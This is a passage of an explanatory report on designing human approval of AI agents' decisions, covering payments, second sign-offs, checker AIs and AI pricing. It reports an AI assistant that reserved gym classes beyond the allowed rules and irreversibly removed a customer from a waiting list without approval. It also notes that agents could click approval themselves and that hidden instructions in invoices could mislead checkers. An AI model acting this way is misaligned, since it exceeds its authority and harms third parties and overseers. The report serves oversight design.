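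A third approach is to break the answer into parts that the approver can edit. In a study of data analysis, dividing the AI's work into editable subgoals and assumptions helped people verify and steer it. For the bakery, the screen might show the roof area, the price per square metre and the share of damage caused by the storm. The approver could then correct the storm's share without repricing the roof.

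### The recorded reason

For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that people write a justification before they approve or reject. If only rejections needed a written reason, approving would be quicker, which would push tired approvers towards accepting.

A useful reason for a decision cites something in the file: "Photograph from last March shows the north side already cracked; reduced to $14,000." A colleague can check that sentence, whereas "reviewed and approved" could fit any claim. The AI shouldn't draft the reason, because its draft would show only that it can justify its own proposal. Even a reason written by a person can become a stock phrase, so someone has to read a sample of them.

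### Why the AI should be unable to pay

If the agent holds the credentials for the payment system, the approval requirement is only an instruction that it might misread or ignore. It is safer to let the agent only submit proposals, and to have a separate payment service, which the agent cannot alter, release money when it receives a valid approval. AWS describes a version in which the approval application holds the credentials and the reviewer acts through that application.

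GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia, working without such a barrier, changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not undo the removal. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advises firms to give agents only the permissions they need for approved tasks and to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

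Microsoft points out that ordinary software permissions determine whether an agent can call a service, but not whether the firm's policies and approval thresholds allow it to do so. An agent permitted to pay $60 refunds can call the same payment service for $20,000, so the service itself must check the amount against the agent's authority limit. Terminal 3, the Hong Kong company with the payroll agent, goes further and enforces such limits in secure hardware, which blocks and logs any action outside them.

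Burugupalli and colleagues recommend judging an agent's risk by everything it could reach through its tools, credentials and connections if a control failed. An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, for example, could press "approve" itself if it runs in a browser where the approver is logged in. Approval of large payments should therefore require something the agent doesn't have, such as the approver's fingerprint or a separate phone.

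### One version, used once

An approval should apply to an exact amount and payee, not to the claim as a whole. After someone approves $20,000, the roofer might send a revised quote for $23,000, and the agent might update the amount before payment. If the approval applies to the whole claim, the insurer pays $3,000 that nobody approved.

European payment law already works this way when customers authorise certain online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only once and only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees. A firm that approves claims in batches should also tie each approval to the individual amounts, or an agent could move money from one payee to another without changing the total.

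Contracts and price lists need a slightly different method. Software can compute a short code, called a *hash*, from the whole document, and changing one comma produces a different code. Just before the commit point, the system computes the code again and stops if it doesn't match the approved one. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal at the IETF, the internet standards body, applies a related idea to AI agents. A person proves who they are and signs the exact action, which produces a receipt that outsiders can check.

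Approval should also expire, because the facts can change while the document stays the same. If an inspector's report on the bakery arrives a week after approval, the amount and payee still match, but there may no longer be a reason to pay the $20,000. The right period depends on how quickly the facts change, so a day may be too long for a fuel price and needlessly short for a contract.

### When nobody answers

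A request may go unanswered because the approver is ill, busy or on holiday. Paying the claim anyway would treat silence as consent, and a fraudster could exploit this by filling the queue with hundreds of claims.

In its guidance on decisions, AWS recommends sending a timed-out request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. For changes to agents, AWS accepts automatic approval after a time-out when the risk is low, but recommends sending higher-risk changes to a backup approver. The $20,000 claim should go to a backup approver.

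The backup approver needs the same authority and the same file as the first approver, and enough time to review it, so the handover has to happen well before any deadline. If a payment is due on Friday, a backup who receives it at four o'clock that afternoon may rush the approval. Blocking the payment is the last resort, and if that happens, someone should tell the bakery's owner about the delay.

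### The log

AWS proposes recording the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the response for each approval. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling AI agents, adds to this list the information available at the time, the rule that applied and the outcome of the action. It also requires a cryptographic signature on each entry so an auditor can detect later changes.

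These details still don't prove that the approver saw last year's photograph. The firm has to keep a copy of the file as it appeared on the screen and a record of which documents the approver opened.

Logs can also show when an approver's attention is fading. IMDA suggests tracking response times, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews take longer for more complex cases. An approver who spends the same 40 seconds on a $20,000 roof claim as on a broken window is probably not paying enough attention. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being informative once people know about it. For example, an approver can make a review look longer by leaving the file open without reading it.

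### How many approvers?

An insurer sends 600 claims a day to its approvers. A careful review takes 12 minutes: 8 to check the evidence and 4 to open the file and record the decision. Each approver has 360 minutes a day for reviews after breaks, meetings and telephone calls, so the 7,200 minutes of daily work require 20 approvers. If each approver works 220 of the year's 250 business days, the insurer has to employ 23.

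If the volume doubles and the team stays the same, each claim gets 20 × 360 ÷ 1,200, or 6 minutes. Handling still takes 4 minutes, so the time for checking each claim falls by three quarters, from 8 minutes to 2. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Response to 1,200 claims a day | Approvers at work | Minutes of checking per claim | Claims waiting after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 20 | 2 | 0 |
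| Keep the 12 minutes | 20 | 8 | 3,000 |
| Hire | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Release the 600 least risky claims without approval | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Reviewers working faster is the most likely outcome because nobody has to choose it. A backlog brings complaints and hiring needs a budget, but quicker approvals look like higher productivity. A firm can prevent this by planning around a minimum review time per claim. When the team can no longer meet it, a manager must choose between accepting a backlog, hiring more reviewers and releasing some claims without review. Releasing claims may well be the best choice if the AI rarely makes errors on them and each error costs little.

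A better file also reduces the number of approvers needed. If it cut the handling time from 4 minutes to 2, the original 600 claims would need 17 approvers at work instead of 20, with the same amount of checking. These figures assume that claims arrive at a steady rate. After a big storm, even a well-staffed team will need help or have to let claims wait.

### Three months of overseeing an AI tutor

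Approvers with enough time may still lose interest. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed anonymised chats between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, at least five a week, and wrote feedback on how the AI should have behaved. They saw the chats only afterwards, so they couldn't stop a bad answer from reaching a student.

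The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but the work bored them. One said it was "like a chore". They also didn't know whether their feedback changed anything, and it didn't for the first two months.

In week nine, the researchers used the feedback to revise the AI's instructions and added five features to the screen. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which chats to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. They liked receiving comments on their feedback but wanted them more often. They had less to say about saving chats for later and sending messages to students. After the changes, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery, but they still had doubts about whether the work mattered.

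The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. It was small, and the tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks. Its most useful finding for a firm is that the tutors disagreed about how the AI ought to behave, which no screen could fix. One tutor noticed seeing a problem in one chat and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to set the standard. At the insurer, approvers need a written rule on old damage before they can treat bakeries alike, and they should hear what became of their objections.

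### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In their 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities it depends on. An approver needs to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People keep these abilities through practice, and the agent takes over most of the work that provides it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. After two years of approving the AI's prices, a claims handler who used to price roofs may no longer notice that $20,000 is too much, and a new colleague may never have learned to notice.

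Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval, so if tired approvers accept confident, easily skimmed summaries, the systems may learn to produce more of them, making careful review even harder.

The evidence that using AI erodes people's skills is suggestive but indirect. It includes reviews of students who rely on AI, early brain measurements of people writing essays with it, and software developers' accounts of becoming distant from their own code. None of it shows how quickly an insurer's approvers would lose their skills.

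Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They agree that better tools would help but say these can't eliminate the fatigue of a long session. They also reject the idea that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that idea relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated. This last reply is weaker for routine work in which a firm has found an agent's errors to be rare and inexpensive. Even there, the firm needs people who can do the work, to re-review samples and take over if the system fails.

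The paper gathers its remedies mostly from earlier research and does not test them itself. The evidence behind them is uneven.

| Remedy | What the insurer would do | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Hide the AI's amount until the approver enters one | Yes, as a form of cognitive forcing, with mixed results |
| Prompts to reflect | Ask what evidence would change the approver's mind | Similar prompts reduced overreliance in experiments |
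| Rotation | Move people between claims with and without AI | The paper cites a 1996 study of automated systems, which predates AI agents |
| Practice without AI | Have approvers regularly price roofs unaided | The paper gives no test with approvers of AI decisions |
| Enforced breaks | Limit how long anyone reviews without stopping | The case rests on what is known about fatigue, not on trials with AI approvers |
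| Watching for questions | Check whether approvers ask for more information as the stakes rise | No, the idea is new |

Practice without AI is probably the easiest of the less-tested remedies to justify, because if approvers practise on finished claims, their answers can also serve as the insurer's blind re-reviews. Half a day a month would take up six of each approver's 220 working days, so the insurer would have to employ 24 approvers instead of 23.

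## When does a second person's sign-off add protection?

A second approver reduces errors only by catching errors the first one missed. This happens less often than firms might expect, because the two people usually look at the same screen, share beliefs about what it means, and know that the other is also checking. Requiring a second sign-off works better against fraud, which was a large part of its original purpose.

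### What two signatures were built to stop

In maker-checker control, one person (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) releases it. This is a form of *separation of duties*, the principle that no one person should control every stage of a transaction. An employee who can add suppliers, approve their invoices and reconcile the bank account could invent a supplier, pay it and hide the payment.

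| Risk | How a second person helps | What changes when AI is the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A dishonest employee needs an accomplice | Whoever instructs the AI or supplies its documents can steer a payment |
| Slips | A colleague may notice a wrong digit | The AI may repeat one misreading across every file |
| Conflicts of interest | Someone with nothing to gain reviews the decision | The AI earns no commission, but the manager who sets its targets might |

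When an AI agent prepares a payment, a second person's sign-off still provides the old protection against fraud only if that person had no part in instructing the agent.

Much the same reasoning appears in guidance from COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting, finance and auditing associations, whose framework many companies use to design their financial controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that firms separate the ability to configure an AI from the authority to approve its output. In one of its examples, an AI matches accounting records and posts a match to the ledger automatically when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold. People review the rest. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and someone then checks a sample of the results. Requiring a second approval for these changes adds little work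 and a lot of protection, because the threshold governs thousands of entries.

COSO says the amount of human checking should match the risk, and it does not ask for two people on every AI output. It asks for two reviews before an AI that extracts data starts on a new document template, and for two-person control over changes to the rules an AI uses to detect anomalies.

The guidance also distinguishes between approving a match from the AI's output alone and redoing the match from the documents, for all entries or a sample. A manager who only reads the output is relying on the AI, so the firm must keep stronger evidence that the AI works, including the prompt, settings and model version. By that logic, a second manager who reads the same output adds no new evidence.

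### How $280 became $81 trillion

In March 2024, a sanctions filter at Citigroup blocked four payments totaling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, a reprint of a Financial Times report, describes what followed. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system. In April, its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but left in.

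A second official, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the bank processed the entry at the start of the next business day. The entry credited the customer with $81 trillion, more than 500 times Citigroup's market value. Ninety minutes later a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and Citi reversed the entry within hours. No money left the bank. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes Citi's statement that a payment of that size could not have gone out anyway.

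The error was on the screen before anyone typed, and an employee with little practice on that screen had to remove it. The published accounts do not explain why the checker missed it, but the checker probably knew the screen no better. The third employee caught the error by looking at different evidence, the balances, where it was noticeable because it was enormous. A credit of $28,000 might have gone unnoticed there. A fixed rule that blocked any amount above the bank's own value would have been cheaper and more reliable than either the checker or the third employee.

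Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report that the Financial Times saw. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $900 million. Three people had approved the payment: a contractor who entered it, a second contractor who checked it and a Citibank manager who gave final approval.

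The trial court found that all three misunderstood how to enter the payment. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal Citibank account by filling in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker filled in only "principal", and the other two also believed that this was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. The approvers expected money to leave because the interest was going out.

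If three independent approvers each caught 60% of errors, together they would miss 0.4³, or 6.4%. But the three people who approved this payment shared one false belief about the software, so a fourth person who held it would have approved the payment too. Someone could have found the mistake by comparing the entry with the written instructions, which listed all three fields, or by seeing a screen that showed $900 million was about to go to Revlon's lenders.

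Citibank discovered the error the next day, after the money had gone. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial court sided with them. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, partly because the lenders should have suspected a mistake, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so full repayment was implausible. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

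### The arithmetic of two approvers

A second approver adds protection by catching errors the first approver misses, but adds less if the first approver checks less carefully because someone else will also review the decision.

| Arrangement | First approver catches | Second catches, of what is left | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful approver | 60% | No second approver | 40% |
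| Two independent approvers | 60% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| Second mostly defers to the first | 60% | 20% | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% |
| Second defers and first relaxes | 40% | 20% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% |

The two approvers in the last row let through a fifth more errors than one careful approver and cost about twice as much. The firm's records would still show two signatures in every case. A second approver with a low catch rate isn't necessarily lazy, because the first has already removed the obvious errors and left the hard ones.

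Under the cost rule from the earlier example of a $20,000 payment, a second approver is worth adding if the losses they prevent exceed the cost of their review and mistaken refusals. The AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the first approver misses 40% of those errors, so 0.8% of payments are still wrong. An independent second approver who catches 60% of the remaining errors prevents an average loss of $96 per payment, while a less independent one who catches 20% prevents $32. Either approver costs about $59 per payment, so only the independent one is worth adding at this amount.

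If the other values stay the same, an independent second approver pays for itself on payments above about $12,000, and a deferential one on payments above about $37,000. If the first approver becomes less careful, as in the last row, the second signature loses money on payments of any size unless it prevents enough fraud to make up for the extra errors.

### What happens when people share a check

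Hospitals have the longest record of testing second sign-offs, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which errors fell 29%, from 2.98 per 1,000 medicines given with a single check to 2.12 with a double check. The second check therefore prevented about one error for every 1,160 doses. In the table above, an independent second approver cuts missed errors by 60% and a deferential one by 20%, so the nurses' result is much closer to that of a deferential approver.

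Other hospital studies are less encouraging. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Of the review's three good-quality studies, one found a benefit, one found none and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. The paper also cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Usually the first nurse had said or done something that told the second what to expect, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors.

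Some nurses had reasons for treating the second check as a formality. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study in children's units, a nurse asked why anyone should repeat the whole process when the dose hadn't changed: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A claims approver might think the same about the hundredth routine payment to a familiar repairer, and would usually be right.

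Checking independently does seem to help when people actually do it. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants also did better at matching information than at analysing it. A second sign-off may therefore work better for comparing an amount with an invoice than for judging what damaged a roof.

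People can also put in less effort when they share responsibility, an effect psychologists call *social loafing*. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored an automated system with a partner, and expected to be evaluated only as a team, made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as well as people alone, and the pairs had an advantage over one person.

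*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), the closest test of an AI as first checker, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

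Both groups inspected almost the whole surface of each board, took their time and reported high effort. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot paid less attention to the defects they looked at. If so, a firm that records which documents an approver opens, and for how long, could miss a similar drop in attention.

The robot was still useful. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so the robot and a student together found about 98%. If students alone caught 84% of all defects, as they did with those five, they would have found about 81. A somewhat inattentive second checker can be good enough when the first is very accurate, although the remaining errors may be expensive.

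The evidence from radiology is mixed. Dietlind Cymek, who led the robot experiment, told Pinker, in *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, that radiologists who know a colleague has already checked a mammogram "slack off". But European screening programmes have long used two readers per scan because a second reader finds some cancers that the first missed. The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening used AI to assign most scans to one reader, but still used two for those with the highest risk scores.

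### Designing a second sign-off

The second approver should work from the original documents, without seeing the first approver's decision. A simple model is double entry, in which someone types the data again and a computer compares the two versions. *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011) compared ways of checking typed data, and recommends that researchers stop checking data only by eye. If Citi's checker had typed the amount from the original payment instruction, the computer would have compared $280 with $81 trillion.

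A judgement can work the same way. For the bakery's leaking roof, each approver would separately read the photographs and the quote and enter an amount. If one enters $14,000 and the other $19,000, the software sends the claim to a third person. If the two approvers discuss the claim first, they may agree on $19,000 even though neither noticed last year's photograph.

Hiding the first decision does not help if both people hold the same false belief, as at Citibank. The second approver should know something different or have different incentives. One person might judge the roof damage while another, from the payments team, checks the payee and the total leaving the bank. If both earn bonuses for closing claims quickly, neither has much reason to stop a claim. Rank also matters. Zhao and colleagues report that junior nurses hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check because they feared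 annoying them or seeming to doubt their expertise. An approver who does not know whose decision they are checking has less reason to fear offending a senior colleague.

To counter social loafing, the firm should measure each approver separately and tell them the result. If it seeds errors only at the start of the process, the first approver will stop many of them and the second will see mainly the hard ones. The firm should therefore also put some straight into the second approver's queue, made to look like cases that a colleague has already accepted.

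Finally, the firm should reserve a second sign-off for a small number of cases. Zhao and colleagues describe a neonatal unit in Malaysia that retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure for giving medicines. The share of drug calculations checked by a second nurse then fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because no second nurse was free or nurses did not want to interrupt a busy colleague. A children's hospital in the United States had more success with a narrower rule. Its imaging service required two people to verify infusion pump settings, and built the check into a pause staff already took before each procedure. The share of settings verified by two people rose from zero to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors before any reached a patient.

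A narrow rule also costs less to staff. The insurer with 20 approvers for its 600 daily claims would need another 20 to review every claim twice, but only one more to review the riskiest 5% (30 claims) twice. Large payments and changes to a payee's bank details are obvious candidates for a second review. So are changes to the AI's own settings, which are rare and affect every later case.

### A second AI as the checker

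A second AI can check every case for little money and does not get tired. In Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. COSO lists comparing the outputs of independent AI models as one way to validate an AI's output, along with comparison against fixed algorithms. A second AI may well be better than a second person at catching slips, missing documents and contradictions within a file.

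A checking AI is a weaker safeguard against fraud than a second person, because an employee who controls the instructions of both AIs needs no accomplice. COSO's separation of configuration from approval would have to cover the checking AI too, with different people in charge of the two systems.

The two models may also make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 100 claims wrong, and in 30 of them something also misleads the checking AI, such as an ambiguous clause or a photograph missing from the file. If the checker catches 90% of the other 70 errors, it stops 63 and lets 37 through. Raising that rate to 99% would still let about 31 through, and even catching all 70 would leave the 30 errors that both models make.

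This is a problem for the popular design in which people see only the cases where two AIs disagree. Nobody would look at the 30 shared errors, and the models' agreement would make them appear especially safe. The firm therefore needs people to review a random sample of the cases where the AIs agree.

Choosing a checker from a different developer probably reduces the overlap, but both models may have learned from much of the same text, and a hidden instruction in an invoice could mislead both. Giving the checker different evidence should help more. For the roof claim, it could search the insurer's old inspection records without seeing the first AI's reasoning, and look for grounds to reduce the payment. Fixed rules are similarly useful because a rule that compares a total with a limit doesn't interpret the invoice at all.

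A firm can measure the overlap on cases with known answers by counting how many of the first AI's errors the second one accepts. In the example, the checker stops 63 of 100 errors, a catch rate of 63%, even if it is right 99% of the time on a vendor's general test. The firm should repeat the measurement whenever either model or its data changes. COSO describes an AI that looked for duplicate supplier records and failed to find matches once staff had added suppliers in a local currency format. A checker that fails in this way raises no alarms, so staff may assume there are no errors.

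If a person still makes the final decision, the firm must also choose when to tell them that a second AI has agreed. Like the robot's marks on the circuit boards, that agreement could make them look less carefully. It is safer to show any objection at once and reveal agreement only after the person has decided.

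## How are prices proposed by AI approved?

A firm with thousands of products cannot have a person approve every price. It can approve limits within which the AI may change prices, and have people review only the proposals outside them. Quotes for individual customers are few enough for a person to approve, although field evidence suggests that people improve only some of them. A change in pricing policy needs a person's approval because it affects every later price.

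| Kind of decision | Example | What a person approves | Commit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine changes in bulk | An online shop changes 20,000 prices a day | The limits, and any proposal outside them | The new price appears on the site |
| A quote or discount for one customer | A metals seller prices an order of cut aluminium | The quote, if it is large or unusual | The seller sends the quote |
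| A change in pricing policy | A shop starts basing discounts on customers' past purchases | The policy | The system starts to apply it |

Insurance premiums can belong to any of the three kinds but have rules of their own.

### Approving limits in place of single prices

Suppose an online shop's AI proposes 20,000 price changes a day and a person needs 3 minutes to check one. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours a day, or 167 approvers each reviewing for six hours. If 2% of the proposals fall outside the shop's limits and only those need approval, four approvers can check the 400 proposals in a total of 20 hours. The other 19,600 changes go live without human review, which is called straight-through processing.

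The limits then replace most of the checks that approvers would otherwise make. For example, a pair of shoes might cost the shop $35 and sell for $50.

- **A floor and a ceiling.** The shop might let the price fall to $38 and rise to $60. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, mention two failures of automatic pricing that such limits would have stopped. One was a textbook priced at $23 million. In the other, thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.
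- **A maximum change.** A limit of 5% a day stops sudden jumps but not a slide. Seven daily cuts of 5% would take the shoes from $50 to $34.92 if the floor didn't stop them first, so the shop also needs a weekly limit.
- **A limit on total exposure.** If the shop sells $500,000 of goods a day, cutting every price by 5% costs $25,000 a day at unchanged volumes, even though no single price breaks its limit. The software should add up the expected effect of all the changes and hold them if the total is too large.
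- **A stop switch.** Someone on duty must be able to halt all changes and restore the last approved price list. If only the head of pricing may do this, a fault at midnight could last until morning.

When the software holds a proposal, the old price normally stays in force. This is usually safe, but if the supplier now charges $55 for the shoes, the shop loses money on every pair it sells at $50. Proposals caused by a jump in costs should go to the front of the queue. The queue can also grow suddenly during a big sale. If 6% of proposals break the limits, the 20 hours of review become 60, so the shop should approve temporary limits for the sale beforehand.

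*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm at the fashion retailer Zalando that sets discounts between 0% and 70%, with caps on the discount and on the change from one week to the next. Some hotel pricing companies use software that changes prices directly within a set range but needs a person's approval for changes outside it, according to *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023).

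Limits do not catch a wrong price that falls within them, such as $45 for shoes that should cost $50, so the shop also needs to review a sample of ordinary prices again.

### The 4Rs test

Limits can also miss damage that builds up over months. *Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Margins rose 8% in 21 days, but three months later sales were down 40%. The article doesn't name the platform or show that the AI's prices caused the fall. But a firm that watches only margins would notice such a problem late, so its limits should also cover repeat purchases and complaints.

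Candelon and his co-authors propose four questions, the "4Rs", to ask before leaving a pricing decision to an AI agent. Can the firm reverse the decision quickly without creating a harmful precedent? Is it routine enough to standardise? Do explicit internal rules govern it? Could the firm repair an error without a public crisis? If any answer is no, the firm should not fully delegate the decision. The table applies the test to three examples.

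| Question | Shoes fall from $50 to $48 | A wholesale customer gets 15% off | Shoppers who rarely compare prices pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Yes | Doubtful, since the customer may expect it again | Doubtful, once customers find out |
| Routine? | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Rule-bound? | Yes, within the limits | Only if a rule allows 15% | No, this would be a new rule |
| Repairable? | Yes | Usually | Perhaps not |

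The last column shows that the test is best at identifying policy decisions that look like ordinary optimisation. An AI that maximises margins might find that some customers will pay more and raise their prices, without anyone having decided that the firm should do this. Candelon and colleagues recommend a written "pricing constitution" that sets out which data an agent may use, how far prices may differ between customer groups and when a person must approve a change.

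The test ignores the amount at stake, so the cost rule is a better guide for small quotes, such as a $5 discount. The article also offers no evidence that firms using the 4Rs make fewer mistakes.

### Quotes: a metals seller and models of its salespeople

Approving quotes one at a time is practical, but it is unclear whether what salespeople learn from customers, such as how urgent an order is, makes up for the inconsistency of human pricing.

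Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tested automated pricing at an American company that sells aluminium and steel to industrial customers. They used each salesperson's past prices to build a separate statistical model that predicted the margin that person would normally charge, given factors such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the customer. The model applied the salesperson's own pricing habits consistently and did not calculate the best price.

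The experiment lasted eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 separately priced items. The 17 salespeople first entered their own prices, then received an email asking them to confirm or edit them. For a random 58% of the quotes, the email also showed the model's prices. Salespeople moved their price towards the model's in 19% of cases when they saw the model's price and in 14% when they did not, so much of this movement would have happened anyway.

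Even this small response seems to have raised profit. Average profit per item was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without it, an increase of about 11%. Customers accepted more of the quotes, while the profit on accepted orders barely changed. This was one short trial at one company, so the increase could be due to luck. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time.

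The company would not let the model set prices alone, so Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated the effect of doing so, using 11,621 later quotes and a separate model of which prices customers accept. Letting the pricing model handle every quote would have raised expected profit by 4.9%. Sending each quote to either the model or a salesperson, depending on which was likely to earn more, would have raised it by 7.8%. Under this split, the salespeople mostly got the complex orders, such as those with many items or special cutting. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, they also got orders from new customers, about whom a model has little information.

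These results favour routing quotes between the model and salespeople over having a person approve them all. A repeat order for standard sheet could go out at the model's price if that price is within a discount limit, while a salesperson prices an unusual order. Salespeople may not be good at choosing which quotes to handle themselves. After a day when customers accepted many of their quotes, they tended to charge lower margins and pay less attention to the model. One said they were unlikely to follow the recommendation because "I had already put a lot of thought into pricing the quote".

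### Markdowns: Zara and Zalando

Managers can also cost a firm money by pursuing a different goal from the model's. The fashion chain Zara built a system to recommend price cuts during clearance sales. *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast-fashion retailer* reports that the system raised clearance revenue by about 6% in a controlled trial in Belgium and Ireland in 2008. Zara then offered the system to its managers in other countries and left the final decision to them.

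In the winter 2010 sales, Zara's country managers followed 61.0% of the system's recommendations where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. When they departed from the advice, they usually cut prices further, often when the system had recommended no cut. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were more likely to override the system when they expected to have stock left at the end of the sale. Before they had the system, managers had aimed to sell everything, and many apparently still did, although leaving some clothes unsold can bring in more money than cutting prices until everything sells. Zara already paid managers in proportion to revenue, so their pay did not explain the mistake.

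Zara first changed the screen to show managers how much revenue they were earning relative to the full-price value of their stock, which had no clear effect. A year later it added their own figure from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points more than the share other managers followed. A number may be of little use to an approver without a comparison. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the increase. Managers who had followed the system least changed their behavior the most.

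The Zara study measured how often managers followed the advice, but not whether each override lost money. Zalando tested this by secretly blocking its managers' price changes. Its algorithm sets prices by default, and category managers, each responsible for a small part of the range, may propose a bigger discount. A second group of managers approves these discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's budget, so no second person reviews individual prices.

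The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. Zalando took the half of the managers' discounts that it expected to do worst and blocked a random selection of them. Prices rose 30% and revenue fell 60%, but profit rose 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because some of these products had been selling at a loss.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked managers' discounts regardless of how well Zalando expected them to do. On the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell 38% and profit did not change significantly. But blocking the half of the discounts that Zalando expected to do best reduced profit, so the managers who proposed them had known something useful, perhaps about a new fashion. Huelden and colleagues suspect that managers proposed the poor discounts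 partly out of overconfidence and partly because they applied the same discount in every country, whatever the local demand.

Zalando could tell good discounts from bad ones in advance by comparing the profit margins it predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. A firm can therefore use software to check managers' overrides, letting the promising ones through and holding the rest, whereas usually a person checks the software's prices.

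### Hotels: approvers who are too slow

A careful approver may still lose money by updating prices too rarely. Garcia and his co-authors studied millions of price recommendations at nine hotels, where managers had to accept each change or enter their own price. For a given room and date, the recommendation changed about four times as often as the price, which managers updated roughly once a month.

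Garcia and colleagues modelled the managers' behaviour to estimate how much the hotels lost by charging the wrong price. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the loss by only 1% to 2%. Letting the algorithm set prices would have reduced it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain came from more frequent price changes. The managers often had good information of their own but rarely took the time to use it. These gains are estimates because no hotel in the study let the algorithm set its prices.

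The study also suggests that requiring managers' approval can distort the algorithm's recommendations. If managers ignore small changes, the company that designs the algorithm has a reason to exaggerate the changes it recommends. The researchers estimate that recommended changes were about 20% too large, so if a $100 room should cost $120, the manager would see $124. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when it differed from the current price by more than 10%. A hotel would do better to automate small changes and have its manager focus on large ones.

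### Zillow's analysts and the price added after them

The American property website Zillow shows what can happen when a firm changes a price after people have checked it. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. Zillow aimed to make no more than 2% on a resale and to earn its money from fees.

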